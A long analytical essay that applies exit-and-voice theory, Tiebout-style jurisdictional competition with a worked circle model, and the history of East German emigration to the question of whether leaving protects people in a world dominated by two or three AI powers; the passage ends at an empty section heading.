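# Exit, migration and jurisdictional choice as safeguards in a world of few AI powers

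## Exit and voice: what leaving can protect against

In political science, exit means leaving a state, firm or supplier, while voice means trying to change it from within, by complaint, protest or vote. The economist Albert Hirschman introduced the pair in 1970, and scholars have since applied it to schools, trade unions, car makers and countries. It also bears on advanced artificial intelligence. If two or three powers control the technology, does being able to leave one for another still protect anyone?

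An AI pole is a state or bloc that controls frontier AI models (the most capable of their time) and the computing power to build and run them. In late 2026 the United States and China fit that definition. American companies, chiefly Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, have the strongest models, and Chinese developers are their nearest rivals. The European Union has a large market and its own AI law, but its companies do not build frontier models, so it is at most a candidate for a third pole.

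### Hirschman's scheme

One example in Hirschman's *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* is a public school that is getting worse. A parent can move the child to a private school, which is exit, or go to the school board and argue, which is voice. Loyalty is whatever makes a parent who could afford to leave stay and keep arguing.

Hirschman expected the worst results where there is some competition but not much. A firm with many competitors watches its sales and reacts when they fall. A monopoly's customers have nowhere to go, so it has to find some way of hearing their complaints. A school between these extremes faces enough competition to lose its most demanding parents but not enough to suffer from losing them, and officials may even welcome having fewer complaints. Brian Barry, an early critic of the book, pointed out that leaving and speaking up are separate decisions, since a parent can complain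 while leaving or stay and say nothing.

In 1956, the economist Charles Tiebout proposed a more hopeful model, in which households choose among communities based on their services and taxes, so communities compete for residents much as shops compete for customers. The model depends on strong assumptions, including that there are many communities and that people can move freely between them.

Hirschman's book dealt only briefly with states. His later article, *Exit, Voice, and the State* (1978), discusses them more fully, starting with societies that people could leave easily. Among the Nambikuara of central Brazil, as the anthropologist Claude Lévi-Strauss described them, families left a chief who demanded too much or failed to find food, and joined a band they thought better run. No chief could become a tyrant under those conditions, and no state formed either. Easy exit protected people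 from their own chiefs, but it left their societies too weak to resist the centralised states that grew up elsewhere.

### Discipline, refuge and preservation

Leaving can protect in three ways. Discipline means that a government behaves better because people or firms could leave. Refuge means that those who leave are safe, whether or not the government they left changes. Preservation means that ideas and ways of life suppressed in one place survive in another. Each can occur without the others, but people who are optimistic about exit often conflate them.

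Discipline does not require anyone to reach safety, or even to move. Montesquieu thought that the bill of exchange, a written order to pay that a merchant could send abroad, had forced rulers to govern more wisely, because they could no longer seize wealth that they could not find. Hirschman gives a modern case in which people did move. Between 1956 and 1961 about 15 of every 1,000 Irish residents emigrated each year, mostly to Britain, and the Irish began to speak of a dying country. In 1958 Ireland adopted, without opposition, a national economic plan meant to keep people at home. Emigration fell in the 1960s, though Hirschman leaves open whether the plan deserves the credit or whether a weaker British economy simply had fewer jobs to offer. (East Germany, losing people at the same time, built a wall.)

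The discipline imposed by the threat of exit can also push a government in a direction that most of its citizens wouldn't welcome. Hirschman observes that capital often flees when a country tries to tax the privileges of the rich or spread the gains of growth more evenly. The government then responds to the people who can leave, and those who can't are worse off.

In nineteenth-century Europe, emigration usually gave refuge to those who left without disciplining the governments they left behind. Many actual or potential socialists, anarchists and reformers went to America, and their governments were mostly content to see them go. Hirschman cites a statistical study of Italy in the decade before the First World War, which found a weaker socialist vote where emigration was higher. He adds that the departure of so many malcontents may have made it safer for governments to extend the vote to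 the people who remained. If so, emigration helped bring reform by reassuring rulers rather than frightening them.

The Hundred Schools of Thought, the period of Chinese philosophy before the state of Qin unified the country in 221 BC, is a good example of how exit can preserve ideas. Philosophers travelled between rival courts in search of a ruler who would listen, and a doctrine out of favour in one state could find a patron in another. The philosopher William MacAskill, in a passage quoted in Crooked Timber's *On What we Owe the Future, Part 3*, compares the present world to that period and warns that new technology could end such diversity. The same post points out that historians also call these centuries the Warring States period. Most of the people living through the wars had nowhere to go, even though the ideas did. Exit can also protect dissidents without preserving their dissent,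 since new immigrants, as Hirschman notes, tend to keep quiet at first.

### The case for keeping an exit open

MacAskill wants people to be able to move because this could help prevent value lock-in, in which one set of values governs a society for a very long time and hardly anyone can change it. His book *What We Owe the Future* (2022) links lock-in to artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI with roughly the full range of human intellectual abilities. The economist Robin Hanson quotes the argument at length in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, on Overcoming Bias. Software can be copied exactly, so an AGI with fixed goals could outlive its hardware and every human ruler. Whoever controlled it could keep their values in force indefinitely, and if those values had spread everywhere, no competing system would be left to displace them. MacAskill therefore wants many social experiments to continue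 at once. According to *What We Owe the Future Is Liberalism*, a review of the book in Reason, he thinks "fairly free migration" would help by letting people "vote with their feet" against unattractive societies.

But MacAskill also gives immigration as an example of how one culture gains power over others. If most people who can move choose the same destination, free movement brings the world closer to a single dominant culture. One remedy he proposes is international norms or laws to stop any country from becoming too populous. Hanson replies that a central power strong enough to hold nations back like this could itself freeze values in place, and it is hard to see how MacAskill could rule that out.

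Another drawback of plurality is that the rival powers people could flee to might also go to war with each other. Schliesser (2022), in *On What We Owe the Future, Part 2 (some polemic)*, notes that MacAskill praises military rivalry for the inventions it produces when he argues against world government, although two chapters earlier he worries that a war between great powers could end in human extinction.

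The legal scholar Ilya Somin puts more weight on individual choice. In an essay for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, he argues that voters have little reason to study the issues because a single ballot almost never decides an election. People choosing where to live have a strong reason to research their options because their own decision determines the outcome. In his view, a world government would remove that choice, and "there will be nowhere else to go" if it becomes corrupt or oppressive.

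Somin adds that even a small yearly risk of dictatorship adds up over time. He imagines a democratic world government with a 1 percent chance of falling to dictatorship in any year, and gives the risk over a century as 37 percent. That is the chance of avoiding dictatorship for the whole century (0.99^100), so the risk is about 63 percent, which strengthens his argument.

It is less clear how much of this applies to a world with two or three poles. Somin says that problems such as climate change do not require a global state because a few major powers can solve them by agreement. When the powers are few and like-minded, he argues, each knows that the deal will collapse if it shirks. But the same logic would help a few AI poles undermine exit, for example by returning each other's dissidents or adopting the same restrictions. Much would depend on whether the poles were rivals or partners,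 and Somin's argument does not show that they would stay rivals.

Hirschman also argues that exit puts the most pressure on small states, because a large country can easily absorb people and money whose loss may badly hurt a small one. In the largest countries, owners of capital feel they have no better place to go, so they use voice instead, trying to shape opinion and policy at home. By that reasoning, exit disciplines AI poles least, unless the people leaving have skills so scarce that losing them would hurt even a large country.

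Hirschman imagined how many countries could live with free movement. Each would specialise, one in wealth, others in equality, peace or civil liberties, and citizens would come to value what their own country did best. He doubted this would work, because one or two countries often lead in almost everything at once. An AI power that was also the richest and strongest state would be such a country, and people might move there despite its politics.

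The economist Bryan Caplan argues that the existence of freer countries makes totalitarian rule harder to sustain, even if nobody emigrates. Caplan (2008), in *The totalitarian threat*, treats lasting totalitarian rule as a possible global catastrophe. In excerpts posted on Econlib (2005), he asks whether the short lives of past totalitarian regimes were inherent or a lucky accident. Nazi Germany lost a war. The Soviet Union and China became less murderous after Stalin and Mao died, because their successors did not want to continue in the same way. To last, a regime must therefore produce successors as committed as its founders. This is difficult while freer countries exist, because the regime must either let its future leaders learn from the outside world, which weakens their faith in the system, or fall dangerously behind.

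Caplan's mechanism requires at least one freer neighbour, and news of it has to cross the border. 80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism*, which summarises the chapter, says totalitarian rule would be far more stable under a single totalitarian world government or in a world where every government is totalitarian. A world divided between two totalitarian powers would therefore be no better than a world ruled by one. MacAskill's scenario raises a further problem for the mechanism, because an AGI that enforced a regime's values and never aged would do much of what the regime now needs loyal successors to do. Competition from a freer rival might still force changes, but the doubts of the next generation of leaders would matter less.

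### Whether easy exit weakens voice

Some political scientists have concluded from Hirschman's scheme that governments listen only to people who could leave. Swedish governments, for example, kept taxes on invested capital low because they feared that the Wallenberg family would take its fortune abroad. Leonard Schoppa, another political scientist, agrees that being able to leave easily gives people power, but argues that being unable to leave can also give them power, because it makes them organise.

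Suppose a dictator raises the price of water fivefold. Nobody can do without water or move somewhere it is cheaper, so people cannot escape the increase on their own. A few people protest, others see that enough of their neighbours might join to make a difference, and the protest grows. Organising is easier for people who have lived and worked beside each other for years, and such ties form where people stay put. The government may give way before it faces a full revolt. In Schoppa's account, a ruler cannot know in advance how much people will bear, but learns from the early signs of organisation that the latest demand went too far.

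Schoppa then places both effects on one scale, from free exit to no exit. Governments respond to the threat of departures where leaving is very easy, and to organised voice where it is impossible. Across a wide range in between, he expects them to respond to neither. Leaving is too hard for most people to threaten it credibly, but still possible enough to weaken collective action. Many people stay and keep silent, as Barry said they might. Making it slightly easier to leave could therefore make a government less responsive. Schoppa reaches this result by reasoning, not measurement, and he calls for experiments and observational studies to test it. Still, a world of two or three AI poles could easily fall within that range, since some people could leave, but only by giving up a career, a language and perhaps a family.

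Hirschman himself wrote that voice works better when backed by the threat of exit, in a passage that Thierer quotes in *Voice, Exit, and Innovation*. Somin, in a reply to Thierer, goes further and argues that exit undermines voice only under narrow conditions. The people who leave must be able to win reforms that the others could not win without them, must prefer leaving even though their protest would probably succeed, and must have a way out that the others lack. Somin doubts that people who could get what they want at home would bother to move. He also cites studies of school vouchers, which pay for children to attend another school, as evidence that the public schools those children left improved.

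The point about vouchers is fair, but changing schools is a much smaller step than changing countries, and vouchers exist to make changing schools affordable. The doubt about motives is weaker than it looks, because a protest may succeed only if thousands join, while each person decides alone. Someone with a visa and a job offer may sensibly choose the certain gain of leaving. Somin's remaining condition, that only some people can leave, would probably hold between AI poles if borders and immigration rules favoured the skilled and the rich.

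The disagreement is therefore about what happens in particular places, and to particular people, when leaving a power is possible but difficult. Those who stay may gain more leverage over their government, or they may lose the people who would have led the protest.

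## How few jurisdictions can still compete for residents

Schoppa and Somin disagree about places that are hard to leave. Tiebout started from the opposite case, in which moving is free and there is somewhere to suit everyone. The economists Richard Musgrave and Paul Samuelson had argued that no market could show how much people want public goods such as parks and policing, because anyone who understates their wishes can enjoy the park while others pay for it. In *A Pure Theory of Local Expenditures*, Tiebout (1956) replied that local services are different, because a family that moves to a suburb with good schools and high taxes has shown what it wants.

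### Tiebout's assumptions

The model rests on seven assumptions:

1. People can move freely, and go to the community that suits them best.
2. They know what every community offers and charges.
3. There are many communities.
4. Jobs don't restrict anyone's choice. Everyone might as well live on dividends.
5. One community's services neither help nor harm the residents of another.
6. Each community has a best size, at which services cost least per resident, because something it needs (land, or a beach) is limited.
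7. Communities below their best size try to attract people, and those above it try to lose them.

Tiebout wrote that people come closer to what they want as communities become more numerous and more varied. With two or three AI poles, people have few communities to choose from. If they cared about only three yes-or-no questions, there would be eight possible combinations of answers, and two governments could offer at most two of them.

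Tiebout's assumption that people can move freely also fails between countries, since they need a visa, the local language and often permission to leave. Tiebout admitted that moving is costly even between suburbs, and that the match between people and services gets worse as the cost rises.

Competition for residents may work even if most people aren't well informed. *Establishing the Micro Foundations of a Macro-Level Theory*, which draws on a survey of more than 500 American households, argues that a minority of well-informed movers can put enough pressure on local governments to benefit everyone. Between countries, this works only if governments have to offer everyone the same terms. Otherwise, a state can attract a sought-after engineer with a special visa and a tax break without improving anything for other residents.

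Tiebout recognised that one town's services often affect its neighbours. A town benefits when the next town sprays its trees against Dutch elm disease, and suffers when the next town's policing is poor. These spillovers could be far larger with AI. If one power released a model that helped people make biological weapons, moving to the other power would give little protection. Tiebout suggested merging some services where spillovers are large, and gave the FBI as an example. Two AI powers could likewise adopt common safety rules, though people would then have less to choose between.

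Tiebout's model assumes that everyone lives on dividends, so jobs don't affect where people move. In practice, most people need to find work wherever they go. If AI replaced most wages, someone with enough shares would fit Tiebout's assumption better than any worker does now, as long as the dividends followed them abroad. Someone without shares would probably depend on the state for their whole income, and the state could stop paying them if they left. Other countries would also have less reason to admit them, since they would bring neither labour nor a taxable wage.

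### A circle of governments

Tiebout did not calculate how much worse off people become as the number of communities falls, but a model of competing firms can give a rough idea. *Monopolistic Competition With Outside Goods* (Salop, 1979) places firms at equal distances around a circle of customers. Each customer pays the firm's price plus a travel cost that grows with distance. The illustration below replaces the firms with governments and uses invented numbers, so it is not a forecast.

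Let the circle have a circumference of 1 and a population of 1, with n governments spaced evenly around it. Living under a government at distance x costs a resident tx, where distance stands for language, family and unfamiliar laws as well as miles. Each resident costs the government c to serve and is worth v to it apart from tax, perhaps as a worker or a soldier. Every government charges all its residents the same tax and wants the largest possible surplus. Everyone has to live somewhere. (Salop's customers can also buy nothing, but people can't easily do without a state.)

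Suppose government i charges p_i while the others all charge p. A resident at distance x from government i, and so 1/n − x from the next one, is indifferent between them when

p_i + tx = p + t(1/n − x).

Solving for x gives the edge of government i's territory on one side. It has two sides, so its population is

q_i = 2x = 1/n + (p − p_i)/t.

Its surplus is (p_i + v − c) × q_i. If it raises its tax by one small unit, it collects that unit from each of its q_i residents but loses 1/t residents, each of whom was bringing in p_i + v − c. The surplus is largest when the gain equals the loss:

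q_i = (p_i + v − c)/t.

When all governments charge the same tax, each has 1/n of the population. Putting q_i = 1/n and p_i = p into the last equation gives

p = c − v + t/n.

The tax therefore has two parts. Residents pay what they cost the government minus what they are worth to it, and on top of that a markup of t/n, which the government can charge because leaving is costly. With c = 10 and v = 0, the results are:

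| Governments (n) | Moving cost (t) | Tax (p) | Average cost of distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 12 | 11 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 12 | 13 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 12 | 14 | 1 |
| 2 | 12 | 16 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 6 | 13 | 0.75 |

Going from twelve governments to two raises the markup from 1 to 6. It also leaves people further from what they would have liked, as the last column shows. Halving the moving cost t offsets halving the number of governments, so two governments with t = 6 charge the same as four with t = 12. To bring the tax back to 11 with two governments, t would have to fall to 2, a sixth of its original value.

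People about halfway between two governments keep the tax down because they hardly mind which one they live under. Everyone closer to either government benefits from their threat to leave, even those who might never make that threat themselves. *The Circle Model*, a textbook chapter, makes the same point about shops, whose prices depend on their most distant customers.

Being useful to the government also lowers a resident's tax. With two governments and v = 4, residents pay 12 instead of 16. If governments could set a separate tax for scientists worth 20 each, the formula would give −4, so governments would pay each scientist 4 to come. If AI later did their work and v fell to zero, the scientists would each owe 16.

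In Salop's own model, new firms enter until the surplus just covers the fixed cost f of setting one up, which happens when n = √(t/f). With t = 12, a fixed cost of 1/12 leaves room for twelve firms, while a fixed cost of 3 leaves room for two. Becoming an AI pole is extremely expensive, so the high markups of two existing poles might not attract a third. However, free entry in the model produces twice as many firms as would be efficient, because newcomers mostly take customers from existing firms while adding their own fixed costs.

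### When no government wants the resident

The formula assumes that people can afford the tax. If a resident can pay at most y, the government can get no more than y + v from that person. If y + v is below c, it loses money at any tax the person can pay, so a government that only seeks revenue does better by refusing them. With c = 10, v = 0 and y = 8, the government loses at least 2 on each such resident, and every government of this kind would turn them away whether there were two or twelve.

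The same condition applies to current residents. A government that loses money on a resident would save money if they left, so their threat to leave gives them no leverage. Tiebout found it hard to imagine a city trying to get rid of residents, although his assumptions allow for it when a city is too large.

Competition also does little for a resident who is only just profitable to admit. If v rises to 3, a resident with y = 8 is worth 11 in total, and a government that takes all 8 in tax gains 1. With three governments, the formula gives a tax of 11, which this resident can't pay, so each government would admit them but take the full 8, leaving them with nothing.

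AI could push many people below the line by lowering their wages, which reduces y, and the value of their labour, which reduces v. It could also lower c by making education and health care cheaper, so the overall effect is unclear. Real governments also admit some people for reasons other than money, such as family ties or asylum.

### Exit bans and agreements

An exit ban, an official order that forbids a named person to leave, makes t enormous for that person. If t were 120 for everyone, three governments would each charge a tax of 50. As t rises further, taxes are eventually limited only by what people can pay, and the number of rival governments stops mattering. If a ban covers just a few people and the tax has to be the same for everyone, the banned still benefit because others can leave. But a government that can ban a particular person from leaving can usually also treat that person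 worse than others.

A government can make moving harder because it controls its border, whereas a shop can't lengthen the road to its competitor. In the model, each government earns t/n on each resident and has 1/n of the population, so its surplus is t/n². If the moving cost t doubles, every government's surplus doubles. Governments that compete on tax therefore still have a common interest in making it harder to move.

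The governments could also agree not to compete. Suppose there are two governments, t is 12 and residents can pay up to 20. If the governments compete, each earns 6 per resident from half the population, a surplus of 3. If both charge 20, each still has half the population but earns 10 per resident, a surplus of 5. A government that broke the agreement would do best by charging 18, which would win it two-thirds of the population and a surplus of about 5.33. That is only 7 percent more than it earned under the agreement, and its surplus would fall to 3 if the other government then went back to competing.

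With twelve governments, the same agreement gives each a surplus of about 0.83. Moving one place round the circle costs 1, so a government that charged just under 19 would attract all the residents of its two neighbours and raise its surplus to about 2.25. Breaking the agreement is much more tempting than it is with two governments, so a secret or unwritten understanding would be harder to maintain.

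Companies looking for somewhere to invest are closer to the case where t is zero. In an example from *Voting With Your Feet*, a set of teaching slides, two towns get $500 each when both tax an investment at 10 percent. If one cuts its rate to 6 percent, it gets $600 and the other gets nothing. Even so, national governments have negotiated a minimum tax on large companies.

### What people leave behind

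Free movement wouldn't eliminate all exploitation, even with a very large number of governments. In 1981 the economists Dennis Epple and Allan Zelenitz analysed governments that try to collect as much as possible beyond what they spend on services. In their model, as Helsley (2003) explains in *Urban Political Economics*, residents are identical, move at no cost and have no vote, and each government sets a property tax and a level of services. When one government raises its tax, people leave until housing there is cheap enough to offset the increase. Land can't move, so landowners bear the loss. As the number of governments approaches infinity, services become as good as a property tax allows, but tax revenue still exceeds their cost.

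Caplan (2001), in *Standing Tiebout on His Head*, describes the landowner's choice as either staying and paying the tax or selling to a buyer who will pay less for the property because of it. Powell (2004), in *Competition and Monopoly Power in Local Government*, found that most other taxes on property owners also let governments take some money in this way, even if people can move freely.

The economist Vernon Henderson objected that landowners would refuse to join a community that planned to exploit them, so the result depends on fixed boundaries. Epple and Thomas Romer replied that land rarely leaves a jurisdiction in practice. It moves between countries even more rarely. A completed data centre is similarly hard to take abroad, as is a professional licence that no other country recognises. The owner may reach safety abroad while the government they left keeps most of what they had.

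Having few competitors can also make services worse. Helsley describes a model he developed with William Strange, in which profit-seeking developers provide public services to attract residents. With M developers, each acts as if better services were worth only (M − 1)/M of their true value to its residents. This fraction is 11/12 with twelve developers, 2/3 with three and 1/2 with two. When there are few places to live, a developer that draws people away from the others leaves those places noticeably less crowded and therefore more attractive, so improving services brings in fewer new residents.

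Having few jurisdictions may also weaken voice. Helsley reports a result by William Hoyt in which residents of large cities put less effort into monitoring their politicians. Bad policy in a large city makes the whole region a worse place to live, so moving away brings less relief. Local house prices therefore fall less, and homeowners have less to lose from bad government. If the same reasoning applies to countries, residents of an AI pole would have a weak incentive to monitor it when they also have few alternatives to it.

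### Caplan, Hatfield and the American evidence

Caplan argues in *Tiebout Was Wrong… but Why?* that competition is weak even among the thousands of local governments in the United States. His main example is public schools, which transfer money from childless residents to large families and from the rich to the poor. If people chose towns as Tiebout described, many towns would be full of childless people paying very low taxes. Caplan adds that most people strongly prefer a particular region, so they have fewer real alternatives than the number of local governments would imply. Places such as New York have a near-monopoly on what they offer.

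Caplan's more basic objection is that a mayor who finds a cheaper way to provide the same services doesn't keep the savings. He compares this to a quiz that doesn't count towards the final grade. Students won't study harder for it just because the class is large. The circle of governments has the same problem because it assumes that rulers care about the surplus, and a leader who gains nothing from new residents may not bother to compete for them.

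In *Hatfield for Tiebout*, the economist John Hatfield replies that Tiebout's argument was about small, fairly uniform communities. He agrees that large urban governments are inefficient, and notes that Los Angeles County has a population comparable to Switzerland's or Sweden's. He thinks suburbs do better, partly because professional city managers who perform well can move to bigger and better-paid jobs. But he claims only that suburbs are more efficient than state and national governments.

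There is some evidence that more competition helps. *Competition, or Clutter?* (2012), an abstract by Hatfield and Kosec, uses differences in natural terrain to estimate the effect of having more county governments in an American metropolitan area. Doubling the number raised the annual growth rate of earnings per employee by 17 percent over 1969–2006 (so a rate of 1 percent would become 1.17 percent). Income per employee in 2006 was 10 percent higher, and about half of the income effect came from workers becoming more productive. But people can often keep their jobs and friends when they move to the next county, which they can't do when they move from the United States to China.

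Caplan wasn't persuaded by the distinction between suburbs and cities. *Hatfield for Tiebout* argues that competition should have forced inefficient large governments to split up, and that in Tiebout's model the fear of losing residents, not elections, keeps governments in line. Caplan concedes one benefit: local governments differ, so people can shop around for one they find tolerable. He himself spent three months of the pandemic in Texas.

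Neither Hatfield nor Caplan gives much reason to expect competition to discipline an AI power. Hatfield's defence doesn't extend even to Los Angeles, and both powers are far larger. Caplan's concession is more relevant, because two powers could govern badly in different ways and still give each other's dissidents somewhere to go.

The benefit of having several jurisdictions may also depend on how their governments make decisions. In *Political Institutions and Sorting in a Tiebout Model*, Kollman, Miller and Page (1997) simulated citizens who vote for parties and move when another jurisdiction suits them better, while the parties adjust their platforms. Political institutions that became more unstable as citizens' preferences diverged worked relatively badly with one jurisdiction but relatively well with several.

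To explain this, Kollman and colleagues compare the process to simulated annealing, a search method in which a computer accepts some changes for the worse early on so that it doesn't get stuck with a mediocre solution. Unstable politics can similarly move people out of a mediocre arrangement. As people who want the same things gather, they disagree less and politics becomes more stable. A later replication, *A model-to-model analysis of Tiebout competition and local politics*, confirmed the results for one jurisdiction but found that the results for several depend on voters' preferences. It also found little evidence that any of the alternative voting rules made voters more satisfied. The best constitution for a single world state might therefore be a poor choice for one of three rival powers, but these simulations can't show which one the three should adopt.

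### Unequal residents, and rulers who want obedience

In the circle model everyone faces the same moving cost and pays the same tax, but differences in wealth can reverse the conclusion that more jurisdictions are better. Penn (2004), in *Institutions and Sorting in a Model of Metropolitan Fragmentation*, simulated a city of 100 people with different incomes who could vote to split it and then swap places with anyone willing. Splitting the city almost always lowered total welfare and could leave most residents worse off, because poorer residents had benefited from sharing a city with richer ones, who paid a larger share of the taxes. Calabrese, Epple and Romano also found that a single government is often more efficient than several when incomes differ and governments rely on property taxes.

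Penn gives the example of Los Angeles County, where the number of municipalities rose from 45 to 88 between 1954 and 1991. Arcadia attracted wealthy residents and could cut its tax rate while collecting more property tax per person. Compton kept policies that favoured poorer residents, and its tax base shrank as their needs grew. AI powers could diverge in the same way if only the rich can move.

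The model also leaves out rulers who care more about obedience than revenue. Such a ruler might let a productive critic emigrate, as European governments once let socialists go, or keep an unproductive one who would speak freely abroad. Lower taxes would not affect either decision. When many people want to leave, the ruler may prefer to close the border and accept a poorer country, and adding neighbours to the circle would not change that choice.

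## East Germany, 1949 to 1990: leaving one bloc for the other

East Germany lost people to West Germany for years before its government closed the border. East Germany, officially the German Democratic Republic (GDR), belonged to the Soviet bloc and West Germany to the American one, and people unhappy in the East could move to the West. About 2.7 million did so between 1949 and August 1961, roughly 15 percent of the GDR's 1949 population.

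### Why the government built the Wall

Most of those who left were young and well educated, and they wanted higher wages and more political freedom. The GDR made emigration illegal in 1952 and fenced its long border with West Germany, but the four powers that had won the war still controlled Berlin, so leaving through the city was easy. An East German could take a local train to West Berlin, register as a refugee and fly on to West Germany.

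Emigration did restrain the government for a short time. In June 1953 the Soviet leadership, alarmed that about 447,000 people had left since the start of 1951, ordered the GDR to stop forcing farmers into collectives and to ease its pressure on shopkeepers and churches. The East German government announced these changes but kept a recent increase in work quotas. On 17 June workers across the country struck and marched, and Soviet tanks crushed the revolt. This mass protest took place while people could still leave.

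By the summer of 1961 about 30,000 people a month were leaving, and officials warned that the GDR could not carry out its industrial plans without them. Fear of losing people had led to a concession in 1953, but this time Walter Ulbricht, the country's leader, persuaded the Soviet Union to let him close the border in Berlin. On 13 August his troops began to seal off West Berlin, first with barbed wire and then with a wall. At least 140 people later died at the Wall.

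### The exits that stayed open

Emigration continued after 1961, but the government controlled most of it. From 1962 to 1988 the government let about 25,000 people leave each year, more than five for every person who left without permission.

Pensioners could leave most easily. From 1964 they could visit relatives in the West, and West Germany paid the pensions of those who stayed. In the circle model's terms, they cost the GDR more than they were worth to it. The East German government also got rid of prominent critics. In 1976 it let the singer Wolf Biermann give a concert in Cologne and then refused to let him back in.

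West Germany bought the freedom of almost 34,000 political prisoners between 1963 and 1989. It paid about 40,000 Deutschmarks per prisoner at first and almost 96,000 from 1977. West German churches handled the payments, which were mostly in goods. Many of the GDR's prisoners had been jailed for trying to leave, and Erich Mielke, head of the Stasi (the secret police), asked his colleagues why such prisoners should stay and eat the state's food. According to Steven Pfaff's *Exit-Voice Dynamics and the Collapse of East Germany* (2006), only about 5 percent of successful emigrations involved a ransom.

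Everyone else had to apply for permission to emigrate. Michel, Miller and Peters (2023), in *How Authoritarian Governments Decide Who Emigrates*, examined a random sample of 540 application files from East Berlin that were open in the 1980s. The government approved 29 percent of first applications. Active opposition, such as joining a protest or contacting a Western journalist, raised the chance of approval by about 12 percentage points, an increase of roughly half. Professionals were less than half as likely to be approved as the unemployed. Officials wrote in some files that the country could not justify losing a doctor or a nurse.

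This seems to reward people for opposing the state, and anyone who wanted to leave could have pretended to be a dissident. The government guarded against that by making applicants suffer. It put most of them under surveillance, and some lost their jobs or went to prison. Opponents were about 15 percentage points more likely than other applicants to face surveillance or prison. Some applicants gave up, which showed that they could live with the regime. Those who kept applying showed that they would probably go on causing trouble. The effect of opposition on approval was nearly three times as large for fourth or later applications as for first applications.

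The government used emigration to find its opponents as well as to remove them. Dissidents who got out still found refuge, though often after years of harassment. Their leaving put little pressure on the government to behave better, because it wanted them gone.

The method later caused problems for the GDR. In 1983 the country was close to bankruptcy, and West Germany offered it two loans of a billion Deutschmarks each on condition that the GDR relaxed its travel rules. The Soviet Union, which wanted a disarmament deal with the West, also pressed for concessions. First-time applications to leave rose from about 10,000 a year to 57,600 in 1984, and departures rose from about 33,000 to 74,000.

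In a study summarised in Stanford FSI's *Emigration Policy Under Authoritarianism and Incentives to Break the Law*, the political scientist Hans Lueders compared counties that lost many people in 1984 with counties that lost few. Political crime fell in the high-emigration counties in the first year, as the government had hoped. But from 1987 many more people there tried to cross the border illegally, and petitions about exit visas rose by about half. Neighbours had learned that defiance could earn a visa, and they now had friends in the West to join. Lueders also found a 9 percent fall in ordinary crime, but the fall disappears when he measures crime per resident, so these counties may just have had fewer people left to commit crimes.

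### Hungary opens the border

East Germans could also travel to other communist countries, so keeping them from leaving the bloc depended on those countries' borders as well as the Wall. A 1969 agreement let them visit Hungary without a visa, and in return Hungary promised to stop them from going on to other countries without East Germany's permission. Hungarian guards did so for twenty years and sent back many of those they caught.

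In May 1989 Hungary's reforming government began to take down the fence on its border with neutral Austria. It had just joined the United Nations refugee convention, mainly because of ethnic Hungarians fleeing Romania, and the convention forbids sending refugees back to persecution. East Germans on holiday in Hungary began to stay on and wait. On 19 August several hundred of them ran across the border during a picnic that Hungarian activists had organised there, and the guards let them go. Hungary suspended its promise to the GDR on 10 September and opened the border at midnight.

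Hungary had kept this exit shut under an agreement with the GDR. In the circle model, a government breaks such an agreement to attract the other side's residents. Hungary broke this one because it wanted good relations with West Germany, a much richer partner than the GDR, and the East Germans were only passing through. West Germany then extended credits to Hungary, although the Hungarian prime minister, Miklós Németh, insisted that his country did not sell people. The Soviet Union did not intervene, though it had once punished allies for less.

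The table lists the ways out of East Germany alongside the demonstrations that began after Monday prayers at a church in Leipzig. The crowd sizes are rough, and estimates vary widely.

| Monday, 1989 | Ways out that week | Protesters in Leipzig |
|---|---|---|
| 4 September | Thousands wait in Hungary | About 1,000 |
| 11 September | Hungary opens its border to Austria | Police make many arrests |
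| 25 September | Crowds fill the West German embassy in Prague; the first trains take them west | About 5,000 |
| 2 October | More trains leave Prague; the GDR ends visa-free travel to Czechoslovakia | 10,000 or more |
| 9 October | Czechoslovakia stays off limits without a visa | About 70,000 |
| 16 October | No change | About 120,000 |
| 23 October | No change | More than 200,000 |
| 30 October | The GDR restores visa-free travel to Czechoslovakia | About 300,000 |
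| 6 November | The Wall opens on the Thursday | 300,000 or more |

About 25,000 people had left through Hungary by the end of September. When the GDR made it harder to reach Hungary, others climbed into the grounds of the West German embassy in Prague. The East German government agreed to let them go, but insisted that their trains cross its territory so it could present the departures as expulsions. In Dresden, thousands of people tried to reach the passing trains and fought the police at the station.

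Hardly anyone had expected this. An essay in The New York Review of Books reports that opposition leaders in East Berlin were still pessimistic in early July. By 18 October the party had removed Erich Honecker, who had led the country since 1971. On 9 November it announced new travel rules. People still had to apply to travel, but crowds went straight to the crossings. Even on the night the Wall opened, the government was trying to get rid of troublemakers. Superiors told one border commander to pick out the most aggressive people and let them through with a stamp that would bar their return.

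### Hirschman's change of mind

Hirschman's 1970 book treated exit and voice mainly as alternatives, and for most of the GDR's history this seemed right. East Germany's opposition was weak compared with Poland's and kept losing members to the West. In the autumn of 1989, though, the number of people leaving and the number protesting rose together.

Hirschman (1993), in *Exit, Voice, and the Fate of the German Democratic Republic*, accepted the Leipzig sociologist Detlef Pollack's point that these events contradicted his earlier model. Part of his explanation is that leaving had become public. In 1984 people had slipped away "secretly, softly and silently", as a Protestant bishop he quotes put it. In 1989 everyone could see them go, not least on West German television. Seeing them leave showed others how many people were unhappy, and how little the government could now do about it.

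The departures also roused people who wanted to stay. Some demonstrators in Leipzig chanted "We want out", and others began to answer "We're staying here". Activists later told Hirschman the second chant meant they were staying although they didn't like it, or that the government would not get rid of them. This chant was a threat to a government that had relied on its critics leaving.

Gehlbach (2006), in *A Formal Model of Exit and Voice*, shows how exit can both weaken and strengthen voice. In this model a government and its citizens divide something worth 1. If the citizens leave, they get q_C and the government gets q_L, which together come to less than 1. Unorganised citizens receive an offer of q_C, just enough to keep them. Citizens who organise, at a cost of w, can bargain for half of what both sides gain by staying together, which gives them (1 + q_C − q_L)/2 before the cost. Organising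 is therefore worthwhile when

w < (1 − q_C − q_L)/2.

Suppose w = 0.25 and q_C and q_L are both 0.2. Organising brings citizens 0.5, or 0.25 after the cost, and not organising brings 0.2, so they organise. If life abroad improves and q_C rises to 0.4, organising brings 0.35 after the cost and keeping quiet brings 0.4, so they keep quiet. The better option abroad has stopped them organising, but it has also made them better off. If departures then begin to hurt the government badly and q_L falls to 0, organising brings 0.45 after the cost, which is more than 0.4, so citizens organise again.

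Something like the last step may have happened in 1989, when losing people began to threaten the GDR's existence. But nobody leaves in this model, because a fully informed government always offers enough to keep everyone. The model also assumes that people organise whenever doing so would pay, which is a strong assumption for a country policed by the Stasi. It does help explain why the GDR let some people out. Leaders always gain by making it harder to organise, but stopping people from leaving can backfire because it gives them more reason to organise.

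### Does emigration weaken protest?

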